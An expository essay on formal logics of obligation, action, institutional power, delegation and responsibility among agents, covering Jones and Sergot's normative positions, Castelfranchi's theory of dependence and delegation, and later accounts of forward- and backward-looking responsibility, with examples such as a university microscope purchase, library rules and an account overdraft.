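# Responsibility, Power and Delegation Between Agents: Jones and Sergot's Logic and Castelfranchi's Theory

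## The two research programmes and the questions they answer

People and organisations often act through one another. A firm makes a contract when one of its managers signs, and the manager may have left the drafting and the choice of supplier to somebody else. Two research programmes from the 1990s describe such arrangements among people and computer systems. Andrew Jones, a philosopher, and Marek Sergot, a computer scientist, used modal logic (logic extended with phrases such as "it is obligatory that") to describe duties, actions and the powers that an organisation's rules give to some of its members. Cristiano Castelfranchi, a cognitive scientist in Rome, worked with Rino Falcone and others on a theory of what agents can do for themselves, what they need from others, and what happens when one leaves a task to another. Power is central to both accounts, but the term has a different meaning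 in each.

### A purchase

The head of a university department signs a purchase agreement for a microscope, and the university now owes money to a supplier. Jones and Sergot used a department head's purchase as an example in the abstract of their 1996 paper on institutional power. Although the case seems ordinary, it raises several questions whose answers can differ.

The first question is who was able to do this. Anyone can sign the form, but a rule lets only a few people put the university in debt by signing it. The second is who was permitted to do it. *The Technical Contribution of Marek Sergot*, by Barker, Jones and colleagues, gives the example of a priest who has the power to marry a couple but lacks permission to do so. If he marries them, the marriage is valid, but the priest has broken a rule. The third question is who must pay. The university must, although it cannot sign for itself,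 and the head who signed owes the supplier nothing personally. The fourth is who needs whom. The head needs the supplier for the microscope, and the supplier needs the university for the money. The last is who is responsible if the microscope arrives broken or costs twice what the department had.

Real regulations leave some of this open. Under the University of Cambridge's *Authority to Sign Contracts*, heads of department may sign contracts in the ordinary business of their department, but "in respect only of available funds for which they are responsible". If a head signs when the funds have run out, the wording alone does not settle whether the signature has no effect, because the power to sign depended on available funds, or whether the contract holds and the head has broken a rule. Whether the supplier can send a bill depends on which reading is right, though the general law of contract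 may protect the supplier either way. Heads cannot sign contracts to buy land, which the University reserves for the Director of Estates, the Registrary or the Chief Financial Officer.

Suppose the head hands the purchase to an administrator. The administrator may only collect quotations and fill in a form for the head to sign, or may sign it as well. Universities do allow signing to be delegated. In the University of Bath's *authority for signing contracts*, a list of who may sign what, several entries end with the words "or as delegated by" the officer in question. According to FELP's *procurement authority*, guidance for educational institutions, departments with authority to spend are likely to have it only up to a certain sum, and someone more senior must approve larger orders. So the administrator may well have the task without the power to finish it. Meanwhile the head has stopped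 thinking about the microscope and is relying on the administrator, who may have agreed to the job or may just have been left the paperwork.

An agent is anything that can act and can have tasks or duties, such as a person, a program or an organisation. In this story, the head, the administrator and the supplier are agents, and so is the university, since it can owe money and fail to pay it. Jones and Sergot used a similarly broad definition in 1993, when they counted individual people, groups of people and computer systems as agents. Castelfranchi's *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (2011) uses a narrower one. Rain has effects, and a reflex responds to a stimulus, but a real agent in his sense is guided by a goal that it represents internally. A department head meets both definitions. A simple program that reorders paper whenever the shelf is empty would meet the broad definition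 but probably not the narrow one.

A multi-agent system consists of several agents that act in a shared environment, each with its own goals or tasks. The head, the administrator, the supplier and the finance office's payment software form one, and it can produce results that none of them planned, such as two microscopes. An institution is a body of rules that gives acts an official meaning, such as the university's financial regulations or the law of contract. People often call the university itself an institution, but here it is an organisation, and therefore an agent.

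### Jones and Sergot

Sergot came to the subject from programming. He studied mathematics at Cambridge, worked on mathematical modelling in the engineering industry and joined the logic programming group at Imperial College in 1979, according to Stanford Law School's short biography *Marek Sergot*. In 1986 he and five colleagues published *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, which turned the statute into logical rules that a computer could use to work out who is a British citizen. Jones was a philosopher at the University of Oslo and was also attached to the Norwegian Research Centre for Computers and Law. In 1985 he wrote with the philosopher Ingmar Pörn about ideal states of affairs and the less than ideal ones in which people mostly live.

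Nationality law mostly defines a status, so a program can apply it by deduction. Other rules tell people to do things, and people do not always do them. Jones and Sergot took up this problem, which the nationality program could largely ignore, in their first joint paper, *Deontic logic in the representation of law* (1992). They argued that deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, becomes necessary whenever one has to state, and reason about, the difference between what ought to be the case and what is the case. Their main example was the library regulations at Imperial College, a good choice because a library needs rules about returning books and also a way to deal with books that have not been returned.

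Sergot's publication list at Imperial College London, *selected pubs*, has four papers with Jones, but they contain less separate work than their titles suggest. Besides the library paper, there is a second from 1992, *Formal Specification of Security Requirements Using the Theory of Normative Positions*. A normative position is one complete combination of the duties and permissions that agents can have towards some result, and the theory is a method for listing all such combinations. Jones and Sergot took it from the Swedish scholars Stig Kanger and Lars Lindahl, who had put into logic the types of legal right that the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished early in the twentieth century. The third paper, *On the Characterisation of Law and Computer Systems* (1993), is largely the first two joined together. A 1995 chapter, *On the Rôle of Deontic Logic in the Characterization of Normative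 Systems*, is a later version of the library paper.

*A Formal Characterisation of Institutionalised Power* (1996) is the most influential of the four. It analyses the rules by which one thing counts as another within a given institution, as the head's signature counts as the university's promise to pay. Barker and colleagues call it the first analysis of such rules in modal logic. Jones co-wrote that appraisal, so it is hardly neutral, but later formal work on organisations regularly cites the paper.

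The papers share the idea of a normative system, which Jones and Sergot set out in 1993. Logrippo (2007), in *Normative Systems*, quotes their definition, in which law, computer systems and many organisations are all sets of interacting agents whose behaviour one can usefully regard as subject to norms. Logrippo accepts most of this but asks whether a normative system is the set of agents or the set of norms, an old dispute in legal philosophy, and he works with the norms. For the purchase, it seems more convenient to treat the system as the set of agents, as Jones and Sergot do, because the debt arises when somebody signs, not from the regulations alone.

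After 1996 Jones and Sergot worked separately. Sergot generalised the theory of normative positions and automated it in a program called Norman-G, described in *A Computational Theory of Normative Positions* (2001). He also wrote the chapter on the subject for a handbook of deontic logic in 2013. Jones moved to King's College London and was still publishing with José Carmo in 2022 on duties that arise when someone breaks another duty.

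Responsibility is absent from this chronology because Jones and Sergot's joint papers deal with norms, action and institutional power. Filipe Santos and Carmo used these tools to define responsibility explicitly in *Indirect Action, Influence and Responsibility* (1996), as did Santos, Jones and Carmo in *Responsibility for Action in Organisations* (1997). Sergot did not co-write either paper. Roughly, an agent is responsible for a result when it has a duty to bring it about.

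### Castelfranchi and the Rome group

Castelfranchi's group worked at the Italian National Research Council (CNR), first in its Institute of Psychology and later in its Institute for Cognitive Sciences and Technologies. The group started from the individual mind. In his 2011 lecture, Castelfranchi complained that the study of cognition has a Ptolemaic picture of its subject, with knowledge at the centre, where he wanted goals. He argued that action is for goals, that knowledge is valuable because it helps to reach them, and that nobody can model cooperation without asking which goals the partners have and whether they share them.

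In the microscope example, Castelfranchi's approach begins with what the head wants and cannot get alone. The administrator may take on the head's goal, for friendly or entirely selfish reasons, and the supplier ships microscopes for money. The university's regulations matter too, but they work through people's minds. Castelfranchi lists norms and orders among the sources of an agent's goals, alongside desires and bodily needs, and adds that an agent can violate a norm and must have some motive for keeping it. Jones and Sergot's account requires no such motive, so the university owes the money even if everyone in the finance office has forgotten the invoice. This is the right result about the debt, but it doesn't explain why the university usually pays.

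Castelfranchi's main works appeared over the same decade as Jones and Sergot's. He published *Social Power* in 1990 and *Dependence Relations among Autonomous Agents*, written with Maria Miceli and Amedeo Cesta, in 1992. In *Foundations for interaction*, Castelfranchi, Cesta and Miceli (1993) claimed that any theory of how intelligent agents interact presupposes a theory of how they depend on one another. In short, one agent depends on another if it lacks something for its goal that the other has. This is a strong claim because it makes messages, protocols and negotiation, on which builders of multi-agent systems spent much of their effort, secondary to dependence, since an agent that needs nothing from others has little reason to negotiate.

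Work on delegation followed a few years later, when Castelfranchi and Falcone published *From Task Delegation to Role Delegation* in 1997. *On behalf of* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1997) distinguished levels of delegation and of help and examined the conflicts that arise between them. *Towards a Theory of Delegation for Agent-Based Systems* (1998) is the fullest early statement of the theory.

The two groups belonged to overlapping research communities. Between 1993 and 1997 a European working group, ModelAge, sought one formal model of an agent for many fields of computing. The summary of its aims, *ESPRIT Basic Research Working Group 8319*, combines the two approaches by describing agents that have goals and beliefs and whose outward behaviour often obeys normative rules. The CNR's Institute of Psychology organised the last ModelAge workshop, according to the description of *Formal Models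 of Agents* (2000), and Falcone and Castelfranchi presented their paper on levels of delegation there. In 2002 Castelfranchi co-edited the conference proceedings in which Sergot, with Alexander Artikis and Jeremy Pitt, published a paper on specifying societies of computer agents. Later researchers on organisations have drawn on both groups' work. For instance, Grossi, Royakkers and Dignum (2006), in *Organizational Structure and Responsibility*, cite the 1996 paper on institutional power and Castelfranchi and Falcone's work on role delegation.

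### How to read an operator and an axiom

Most of Castelfranchi's ideas can be stated in plain words, but Jones and Sergot's need a little notation. Let A stand for the sentence "the university pays the supplier". Then OA is the sentence "it is obligatory that the university pays the supplier". The letter O is a modal operator, which means it turns one sentence into another whose truth is not determined by whether the first is true. For example, knowing that the university has paid does not tell us whether it had to. The word "not" is different, because if A is true, "not A" must be false. The operators for permission, for action and for what is official in an institution can also be read as a phrase ending in "that", followed by a sentence.

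An axiom is a formula that a logician takes to be true whatever sentence replaces its letters. A common axiom for obligation is OA → PA, which reads "if it is obligatory that A, then it is permitted that A". If the university must pay, it may pay. Something is permitted when its opposite is not obligatory, so the axiom excludes any set of rules that both requires a payment and forbids it. Finance offices can easily produce such rules. For example, one rule may require payment of every invoice within thirty days while another forbids payment without an order number, and then an invoice arrives without one. Somebody who thinks that both duties are then real has a reason to reject the axiom.

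Logicians of obligation also deliberately omit the axiom that whatever is obligatory happens. Logrippo points out that something close to this axiom often holds in computing. If a firewall has a rule against packets from a certain address, those packets do not get through, and "forbidden" just means that something will not happen. He infers that plain rules, which link an event and a condition to an action, can handle many cases, and he warns against using modal logic everywhere. This is surely right for firewalls. He also extends the point to law, using the code of Hammurabi as his example. Its article on theft sets what the thief pays, thirtyfold if the stolen animal belonged to a god or the court, and a reader can treat it as a rule of the same form as the firewall's.

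One could write the university's duties in that style, for example as "if a payment is more than thirty days late, add interest". A program could calculate the bill from this rule alone. But the rule would be the same if the university were free to pay late for a fee, as a library might sell longer loans. Jones and Sergot wanted a representation of the rules to make explicit such things as whether a late payer has broken a duty or bought an option, and this takes something like the operator O.

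## A logic of what agents do and what they ought to do

Whether a late payer has broken a duty depends on what it did and what it ought to have done. If Jones and Sergot are right that law, computer systems and organisations are all normative systems, this comparison matters in all three. In their definition, which Logrippo quotes, norms determine agents' rights as well as their duties and permissions, so one specification could cover a hospital's nurses, its patient database and the law on medical records. The strength of their thesis depends on how well the logic can describe such systems.

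### Rules that people can break

Visser, van Kralingen and Bench-Capon (1997), in *A Method for the Development of Legal Knowledge Systems*, reprint the four library regulations that Jones and Sergot used as their main example. Borrowers must complete a separate form for each volume. They should return books by the due date. They may not exceed their allowance of books on loan: six for undergraduates, ten for postgraduates and twenty for academic staff. The library will not issue a book to a borrower who has one overdue.

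If a programmer enters the rule about due dates as a plain fact, "every book is back by its due date", the system will contain a contradiction as soon as a student keeps a book too long, and in classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction. The rule about overdue books also becomes useless, since it applies only to people who have broken the rule about due dates. If the programmer enters "it is obligatory that every book is back by its due date" instead, the late book causes no contradiction. Logrippo remarks that people who find an inconsistency in a database usually go on trusting the rest of it. That is true, but they also look for the faulty entry, and here there is none because the student really is late.

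Jones and Sergot distinguished regimentation, which makes it impossible to break the rules, from regulation, which leaves agents able to disobey. A library can easily regiment its borrowing allowance, because the program at the issue desk can refuse an undergraduate a seventh book. The program can't enforce due dates this way, since the book is in the student's room. Even where software can block an action, O is useful for stating what the software is meant to achieve. Logrippo gives the example of a hospital policy that the accounting department shall not see patients' health history. He treats the policy as a requirement and the access rules in the computer as its implementation. If a programmer makes a mistake and an accountant opens a record, one needs the requirement to explain what went wrong. In *On the Rôle of Deontic Logic in the Characterization of Normative Systems*, Jones and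 Sergot extended their argument from law to the specification of computer systems.

They also complained that people who discussed deontic logic paid too much attention to the surface wording of statutes. The library rules support this complaint. The rule about overdue books is worded as a prediction ("no book will be issued") but is plainly an instruction to the staff. The rule about allowances mentions only borrowers, but Visser and colleagues saw two possible norms in it, one forbidding the borrower to exceed the allowance and one forbidding the librarian to issue a book to somebody who has reached it. To distinguish these norms, the logic must be able to state who does what.

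### The axioms for O and Ex

In his handbook chapter *Normative Positions*, Sergot takes the logic of both action and obligation from Kanger and Lindahl. In the formulas, ¬ means "not", ∧ "and", ∨ "or" and ↔ "if and only if". Permission needs no axioms of its own because PA is short for ¬O¬A.

| Axiom or rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| If A and B are logically equivalent, OA ↔ OB | Rewording a duty does not change it |
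| O(A ∧ B) → (OA ∧ OB) | A duty to have both is a duty to have each |
| (OA ∧ OB) → O(A ∧ B) | Separate duties add up to a joint one |
| ¬O(A ∧ ¬A) | No contradiction is obligatory |
| If A and B are logically equivalent, ExA ↔ ExB | Rewording a result does not change who brought it about |
| ExA → A | If x brings it about that A, then A is so |

These axioms imply that whatever is obligatory is permitted. If it were obligatory that the university pays and also obligatory that it does not, the two duties would combine into a duty to pay and not pay, but no contradiction is obligatory. So OA excludes O¬A, and PA means that O¬A does not hold. Anyone who thinks that an invoice without an order number creates two real and conflicting duties must therefore give up one of the axioms in this argument. The axiom that combines duties seems the better one to give up, because it is easier to believe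 in two duties that nobody can meet together than in one duty to do the impossible.

The axiom that splits duties also has an odd consequence, which the Danish philosopher Alf Ross noticed in the 1940s. If it is obligatory that the head signs the form, then it is obligatory that the head signs it or shreds it. This follows because "the head signs" is logically equivalent to "the head signs, and the head signs or shreds", and the axiom lets one detach the second half. Sergot concedes that both axioms can be called simplistic but considers their faults relatively benign for his purpose. This seems fair, since he uses the logic to sort combinations of duties about a given result and doesn't need to draw advice from it. He leaves out the standard system's rule that every logical truth is obligatory, because it doesn't affect the sorting.

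Sergot lets Ex stand for any of a range of action operators that philosophers have proposed, and he deliberately assumes only the two properties that his theory needs. The axiom ExA → A means that a failed attempt does not count as bringing about A. The converse does not hold, since the book may be back because a cleaner found it. The axioms do not cover intention or knowledge, so a head who signs the wrong form by mistake still brings about a debt. They also leave out the means used, the time the action takes and the order of events.

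### Why bringing about A and B is not bringing about A

Jones and Sergot's action logic cannot contain a general splitting axiom for action to match the one for duty, though such an axiom seems plausible. Under it, if the administrator brings it about that the form is complete and on the head's desk, then the administrator brings it about that the form is complete. But the logic also has a rule that nobody brings about a logical truth, because "it is raining or it is not" would be so whatever anyone did. Norman and Reed (2009) point out in *A Logic of Delegation* that the axiom conflicts with this rule.

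1. Suppose that Ex(A ∧ B) → ExA holds for every A and B.
2. Let x bring about some ordinary result C, so that ExC is true.
3. Let T be a logical truth. Then C is logically equivalent to T ∧ C, and by substitution Ex(T ∧ C) is true.
4. By the supposed axiom, ExT is true, so x has brought about a logical truth.
5. The further rule makes ExT false.

Norman and Reed describe the result as a contradiction. Strictly, the contradiction arises only if somebody does something. The axioms alone are consistent, but they imply that nobody ever brings anything about, which is almost as bad. The same steps rule out the inference from ExA to Ex(A ∨ B), since B could be ¬A.

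Norman and Reed take the other option. Their operator for being responsible for a result has the splitting axiom and lacks the rule about logical truths, so an agent responsible for anything is also responsible for its raining or not raining. This may be harmless for responsibility, but it is worse for action, because Ex is meant to pick out what x made happen. Jones and Sergot's choice has a drawback too. If the head has a duty to bring it about that the form is signed and dated, one can derive that it ought to be signed, but not that the head ought to bring about the signature. Whoever writes the rules has to state both duties if both matter.

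### The library book

Let b be a borrower and let R stand for "the book is back in the library by the due date". Sergot writes b's duty as OEbR, "it is obligatory that b brings it about that R". This equates "b ought to do it" with "it ought to be the case that b does it". Sergot notes that critics doubt this equivalence, and that the formula does not cover the sense in which somebody is accountable for ensuring a result.

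OEbR implies OR, so the book ought to be back. This is because EbR implies R, which makes EbR equivalent to EbR ∧ R, and O distributes over conjunction. OEbR also implies that nobody else may bring it about that the book stays out. If b's flatmate a were permitted to do that, the book's absence would be permitted, which contradicts OR.

The formula does not settle whether the flatmate may return the book, and three answers are compatible with it:

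- OEaR, so that a must return it as well. The logic allows two agents to bring about the same result, as when they carry a heavy box in together.
- PEaR ∧ P¬EaR, so that a may return it and may leave it alone.
- ¬PEaR, so that a may not return it, which could be the rule for a rare manuscript.

The right answer depends on whether a may return the book and, if so, whether a may refrain from doing so. The regulations quoted above do not specify this, though most libraries would presumably accept a book from anybody.

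This makes OEbR look slightly wrong. If the flatmate returns the book unprompted and on time, R is true but b has not brought it about, so by the formula b has broken a duty, though a librarian would not think so. The regulation requires only that books be back and does not name an agent, which is closer to OR. But OR alone gives b no special role. When b asks the flatmate to return the book, one may want to say that b brought about its return indirectly, and the logic needs a second action operator to express this.

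### The fence

Sergot adapts his other main example from Lindahl. Neighbours a and b own adjoining land, and F stands for "there is a fence on the boundary". What does it mean that a has a right to put one up? Sergot builds up an answer in stages:

- PEaF: a may bring it about that there is a fence.
- ¬PEb¬F: b may not bring it about that there is none.
- ¬OEaF: a does not have to bring it about that there is one.
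- P(EaF ∧ ¬EbF): a may do it without b's taking part.

The neighbours are in the same situation, so the same four formulas hold with a and b exchanged. Together the formulas come close to what lawyers call a vested right. They leave out other ways b can interfere, such as bringing it about that a does not bring about the fence, Eb¬EaF. They also leave out failed attempts to interfere, which, as the logician David Makinson pointed out, may still infringe a's right. And they do not include the duties that b acquires by interfering, such as a duty to pay for the damage.

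The formulas bring out questions that an ordinary statement of the right would hide. One is whether the boundary may be without a fence. Neither neighbour may bring about the fence's absence, so if its absence is permitted, it must be permitted in the case where neither of them brought it about. The axioms imply this conditional, but they do not settle whether the absence is permitted. It is also open whether a third person may put up a fence between the two properties.

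Now suppose a by-law requires at least one of the neighbours a and b to put up the fence between them, but lets them choose who does it. In symbols, this is O(EaF ∨ EbF). The by-law permits a to put up the fence alone, b to do it alone, or both to do it. Somebody puts up the fence in each case, so the joint duty holds. But a stays idle in one permitted case, so OEaF is false, and b stays idle in another, so OEbF is false too. Each neighbour may still put up the fence or leave it to the other, and still may not bring about its absence, so all eight formulas about their rights remain true. The by-law forbids the case in which both do nothing, and a list of each neighbour's individual duties and permissions cannot express this. A manager who tells two employees that one of them must answer the phone creates the same kind of duty.

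### Generating every position

Hohfeld looked for the basic kinds of legal relation and found four concerning duties: right, duty, privilege and no-right. If the supplier has a right that the university pays, then the university has a duty to the supplier to pay, and these are the same relation described from each side. If the university has no duty to the supplier to refrain from buying elsewhere, it has a privilege of buying elsewhere, and the supplier has a no-right that it refrain. Lindahl and the Kangers observed that the two pairs are not parallel, since right and duty concern the same act, here paying, whereas privilege and no-right concern opposite ones, buying elsewhere and not doing so. Hohfeld had a further group of four for the power to change such relations, which Jones and Sergot formalised separately in 1996.

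Kanger wanted to list every possible combination, and the method is easiest to see without agents. OF is either true or false, and so is O¬F, which gives four combinations. One of them, OF ∧ O¬F, is impossible. In the other three, F is obligatory, forbidden or optional. Exactly one of these holds in any situation, so the list is complete.

Kanger did the same with EaF and Ea¬F in place of F. This leaves six positions for one agent and 6 × 6 = 36 pairs for two. Ten of these pairs are inconsistent because one agent must bring about F while the other may bring about its opposite, as with the flatmate and the book. The other 26 are Kanger's positions for two agents.

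Lindahl noticed that one of Kanger's six positions, in which a may bring about F and may bring about ¬F, covers two different cases. A neighbour who may put up a fence or pull it down may usually also do nothing. A judge may see to it that a prisoner goes to prison or that the prisoner does not, but must do one or the other. So Lindahl started from three mutually exclusive acts: bringing about F, bringing about ¬F, and staying passive. Each is either permitted or forbidden, which gives eight combinations. The three cannot all be forbidden, because the agent would then have a duty to do none of the things it could do. That leaves seven positions for one agent. For two agents there are 49 pairs, and 35 of them are consistent.

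As the by-law showed, pairs of this kind cannot express a joint duty. Lindahl therefore also listed the combinations of what two agents can do. There are seven, because one agent cannot bring about F while the other brings about ¬F. Each position permits at least one of these combinations, which gives 2⁷ − 1 = 127 positions. Sergot split the case in which both agents are passive into two, according to whether F is true anyway. This makes eight combinations and 2⁸ − 1 = 255 positions, which is in effect the finest list these logics allow for two agents and one result.

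| List | Basis | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanger | Duties about EF and E¬F | 6 | 26 |
| Lindahl, each agent separately | Bringing about F, bringing about ¬F, passive | 7 | 35 |
| Lindahl, agents together | Combinations of these acts | 7 | 127 |
| Sergot | The same combinations, with the passive case divided by whether F is true | 15 | 255 |

The number of positions grows quickly. With four people and three parked cars, the size of Sergot's car-park example, there are 32,768 possible combinations of acts and 2³²⁷⁶⁸ − 1 positions, a number almost ten thousand digits long. That is too many to list, so Sergot's program Norman-G narrows them down with questions, first about coarse positions and then about finer ones. Each answer that something is forbidden eliminates every position in which it is permitted. For two of the people and all three cars, Sergot reports that about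 two dozen questions can be enough.

The method is useful because it raises questions about cases that people who write regulations forget, such as whether an administrator with two cars may park both at once. *Formal Specification of Security Requirements using the Theory of Normative Positions* (Jones and Sergot, 1992) uses it to make security requirements precise, above all those about who may have access to what. One of its cases concerns sensitive medical information in a hospital database. Sergot sees no point in looking for a fixed set of basic relations, as Hohfeld originally did, because one can always add detail. He also accepts that more detail may stop being useful. If the positions also cover whether one agent controls what another does, two agents and one result give 65,535 positions, and he doubts that such precision is usable in practice.

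### What the theory leaves out

Legal power, such as the head's power to put the university in debt, cannot be expressed in these terms, because no combination of permissions amounts to it. OEbR also does not specify to whom the agent owes the duty, whereas Hohfeld's duties are always owed to someone. Lindahl himself concluded that Kanger's types of right are better seen as types of duty.

Sergot separates two ideas of this other party. If a father contracts with a school to teach his daughter and the lessons stop, the father can complain, and the daughter loses by it. Makinson tried to define the person who can complain by proposing that b owes a duty to y if y has the power to take legal action when b fails. But people can sue without a good case, so the definition would also have to say that y could sue with some expectation of success, and Sergot sees no clear way to formalise that.

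He is more hopeful about Lindahl's 1994 proposal that x owes y a duty that F if, necessarily, x wrongs y whenever F is false. In Sergot's version, wronging anyone means that something bad has happened, and it is never inevitable that something bad happens. An awkward result, which Sergot lists without comment, is that if x owes y a duty that F, nobody owes anybody a duty that ¬F, since otherwise somebody would be wronged whether or not F were true. So a man who has promised the same room to two colleagues for the same hour cannot owe it to both of them, though most people would think that he does and that his problem is this conflict of duties.

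The logic also has no explicit treatment of time. The due date is part of the sentence R, which is enough for a library book but not for a car park. A gatekeeper may keep a banned driver's car from entering, but he may not tow away one that is already inside. In both cases he brings it about that the car is not parked there, so the formula is the same. In later work, Sergot attaches each action to a change from one state to another, so that the first case starts with the car outside and the second with it inside. Conditions raise a similar difficulty. If Alice may park only when it is raining, it is unclear whether it must rain when she begins, when she finishes or all the way through.

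The last limitation is that the logic has a single, very abstract notion of action. Ex is easily misread as "x does it", and Sergot shows that even Lindahl made this mistake. Lindahl described a man called John who has no business with the colour of his neighbour's house, and took this to mean that John may not bring it about that the house is white. But there are surely permitted cases in which John and the neighbour both bring it about, perhaps because John helps with the painting. If it is permitted that both do so, then by the axioms it is permitted that John does so, and the prohibition is false. A more sensible prohibition would have to mention John's acting alone, or against the neighbour's wishes, and the axioms for Ex do not deal with wishes. Sergot accepts that a full theory of organisations would probably need several action operators, and he mentions Santos, Jones and Carmo's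 distinction between direct and indirect action.

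## Responsibility as a duty and as blame for a result

Santos and Carmo (1996) defined an agent as responsible for A if and only if it has an obligation to ensure A, as de Lima, Royakkers and Dignum (2008) report in *Towards a Formalization of Responsibility*. They had in mind cases where an agent meets a duty through someone else. A borrower who sends a flatmate to the library with the book has surely met the duty to return it, and a department head who gets the administrator to collect quotations has normally met the duty to obtain them. Because "ensure" covers both what an agent does itself and what it gets others to do, the definition needs a logic that can tell the two apart.

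### Acting directly and acting through others

Let ExA keep its broad meaning, in which the means don't matter, and let EᵈxA mean that x brings about A directly, by its own act. Carmo (2007), in *Logics for modeling (organized) collective agency*, lists what nearly all logics of this family assume about action. Besides the axioms already given for Ex, and the rule that nobody brings about a logical truth, he includes (ExA ∧ ExB) → Ex(A ∧ B), so that whoever brings about two results brings about both together. None of this separates direct from indirect action. According to Pacheco (2001), in *Especificação Normativa de Agentes Institucionais e da Interacção entre Agentes*, a thesis that Carmo supervised, Santos and Carmo separated them by what follows when one action operator stands inside another. For two different agents x and y, the characteristic principles are:

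- EᵈxEᵈyA → ¬EᵈxA: if x directly gets y to do it, x has not done it directly.
- ExEyA → ExA: if x ensures that y ensures A, then x ensures A.
- EᵈxA → ExA: doing something directly is one way of ensuring it.

In the microscope purchase, let h be the head, a the administrator and Q the sentence "three quotations are on file". The head tells the administrator to collect the quotations, and the administrator does, so EhEaQ is true. By the second principle, EhQ is also true, so the head has met the responsibility OEhQ. If the regulations had required the head to collect the quotations in person, the duty would be OEᵈhQ, and the head would have broken it, because the first principle makes EᵈhQ false. People don't usually write such rules about quotations, but they do write them about signatures and interviews with job candidates. With only one action operator, both rules would be written the same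 way.

The broad operator helps only if the head started the process. If the administrator collects the quotations unprompted, the head has still failed by this definition, just as the borrower fails when a flatmate returns the book unasked.

A logic of ensuring also has practical uses. Santos and Carmo's *A modal action logic based framework for organization specification and analysis* (1996) describes an organisation by its members' capabilities and the power relations among them, and uses a theorem prover to answer questions such as whether a given agent can ensure a task, or whom a member of the public should approach with a problem. *A Logic of Agent Organizations* (2018) likewise takes being responsible to mean making sure that something is achieved, either directly or by delegating it.

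Nesting one action operator inside another causes a problem once we add duties. Suppose the head has a duty to get the supplier to cut its price. If the head does this, the supplier cuts its price. By the same reasoning that led from "b must return the book" to "the book must be back", the supplier then has a duty to cut its price, which is absurd because the supplier never agreed to anything. Carmo calls this the transmission of obligations and finds it clearly unacceptable. To avoid it, he weakens O so that a duty no longer passes to everything that follows from it. Pacheco also considers treating each agent's duties as basic, instead of building them from O and Ex, and keeps nested actions out of her own logic. Weakening O seems the better choice here, because without nested actions we cannot state that the head acted through the administrator.

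### Trying, and having done enough

If the head sends the order and it gets lost in the post, the definition cannot express that the head tried. Santos, Jones and Carmo (1997), in *Action concepts for describing organised interaction*, therefore added a second distinction, between action that succeeds and action that may not. Carmo writes HxA to mean that x has attempted to bring it about that A. Unlike ExA, HxA does not imply A, and it presupposes intention. An agent has full control over A if it succeeds whenever it tries, written HxA → ExA.

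Santos and colleagues were interested in how agency passes from one member of an organisation to another, and in when the organisation recognises that somebody has fulfilled a responsibility. This recognition is separate from success. If a university wrote the head's duty as OEhS, where S stands for "the order has reached the supplier", the head would have failed because the letter was lost. If it wrote OHhS, the head would not be at fault. Most job descriptions probably mix the two kinds of duty without saying so, and people argue about which was meant after something has gone wrong.

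### Alice and the overdraft

De Lima and colleagues test the definition on the example of Alice, who works in a company's finance department. The director tells her that she now decides when to move money between the company's accounts, and makes her responsible for keeping every balance positive. On Tuesday account 1 holds 10,000 euros and account 2 only 50. The company will spend 5,000 from account 2 on Tuesday or Wednesday. Alice leaves the transfer until Wednesday, but the company spends the money on Tuesday, and the director tells her she is responsible for the negative balance.

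Let B be "account 2 is positive". When the director gives Alice the job, "responsible" means OEaB, Santos and Carmo's definition, under which she has a duty to see to it that B. When the director complains that she is responsible for the overdraft, the word means that she is to blame. It cannot mean a duty here, because putting the overdraft into the definition gives OEa¬B, a duty to overdraw the account, which by the axioms contradicts the duty she has. De Lima and colleagues call the first kind of responsibility forward-looking and the second backward-looking. They take the second from philosophical work on blame, in which an agent is responsible for a wrong if it freely, knowingly and intentionally behaves in a way that was necessary for the wrong to occur.

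Their formal account starts from a set of states and what every agent can do in each of them. Together the agents' actions determine the next state. A strategy σ fixes what to do in each state. The formula [C:σ]XA means that if the group C follows σ, A will hold in the next state whatever the others do. ⟨⟨C⟩⟩XA means that C has some strategy with this effect. If C is the empty group ∅, A will hold next whatever anyone does. Finally, each group has a marker vC, which is true in states where C has violated a duty, and the model guarantees that from every state there is some way to avoid the violation. The definitions are then:

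- C has a duty that A should hold next if ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X(¬A → vC). In every possible next state where A is false, C is in violation.
- C has forward-looking responsibility for A if it has this duty and also ⟨⟨C⟩⟩XA, the ability to meet it.
- C has backward-looking responsibility for vC, if it follows σ, when [C:σ]XvC is true and following σ amounts to attempting vC.

In the technical sense used here, a group attempts a result if it makes the result happen although things could have gone otherwise, or lets it happen although the group could have prevented it.

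If Alice has forward-looking responsibility for B and follows a strategy that makes B certain to be false, she is to blame for B being false.

1. By the definition of duty, every next state in which B is false is one where Alice is in violation.
2. So her strategy makes the violation certain.
3. The violation was avoidable, because the model always leaves a way round it.
4. Making an avoidable thing certain is one form of attempting it, so Alice has backward-looking responsibility for the violation.

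This improves on the 1996 definition, which includes the duty but gives no way to derive the complaint from it. The ability clause also excludes people whose job was impossible from the start, whereas OExA may be true of someone who has no means of bringing about A. Oddly, the proof never uses that clause, so it also covers a case where two officers must both turn a key to launch a missile and one refuses. He could not have launched it alone, but his refusal made failure certain, and he is to blame if he had a duty about the launch.

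The account has more trouble with Alice herself. De Lima and colleagues derive her blame only by assuming that waiting leads to a violation whatever the company does. In the story, waiting was a gamble. The company might have spent the money on Wednesday, after the transfer, and then nobody would have complained. People are often blamed for taking a chance that turned out badly, but the definition excludes these cases because it requires the violation to be certain. De Lima and colleagues acknowledge another limit, which is that they assume Alice knows what the spending will do to the balance. If she did not, one would probably not blame her. Despite its name, their notion of an attempt involves only what the agent did and could have done, not its knowledge or intentions.

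### Duties and results that belong to several agents

When a group has a duty, it may be unclear who is answerable for it. Carmo insists that only the acts of agents can be obligatory, because when a duty goes unmet one has to know who might be punished. He therefore rejects a duty on "some member" of a group, which would also pass automatically to any larger group. If the group always acts together, he prefers to put a duty on each member. If a football team must score five goals, for example, each player must bring it about that the team scores five, rather than score five alone. A duty to attempt this is more reasonable for the goalkeeper. If some members act for the rest, Carmo expects the group's own rules to name who bears the duty.

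Results can also belong to a group without any such rules. Suppose the head orders a microscope, and the administrator, thinking that the head has forgotten, orders one too, so the department ends up with two. Sergot extended the logic of action to groups that bring something about together, perhaps unwittingly. Roughly, a group brings about A if its members' actions make A certain, whatever everybody else does, and A was not inevitable anyway. Neither the head nor the administrator meets this condition alone, but together they do, even though they had no common plan and neither knew what the other was doing. The 1996 definition does not cover this case, because nobody had a duty to ensure that there were two microscopes.

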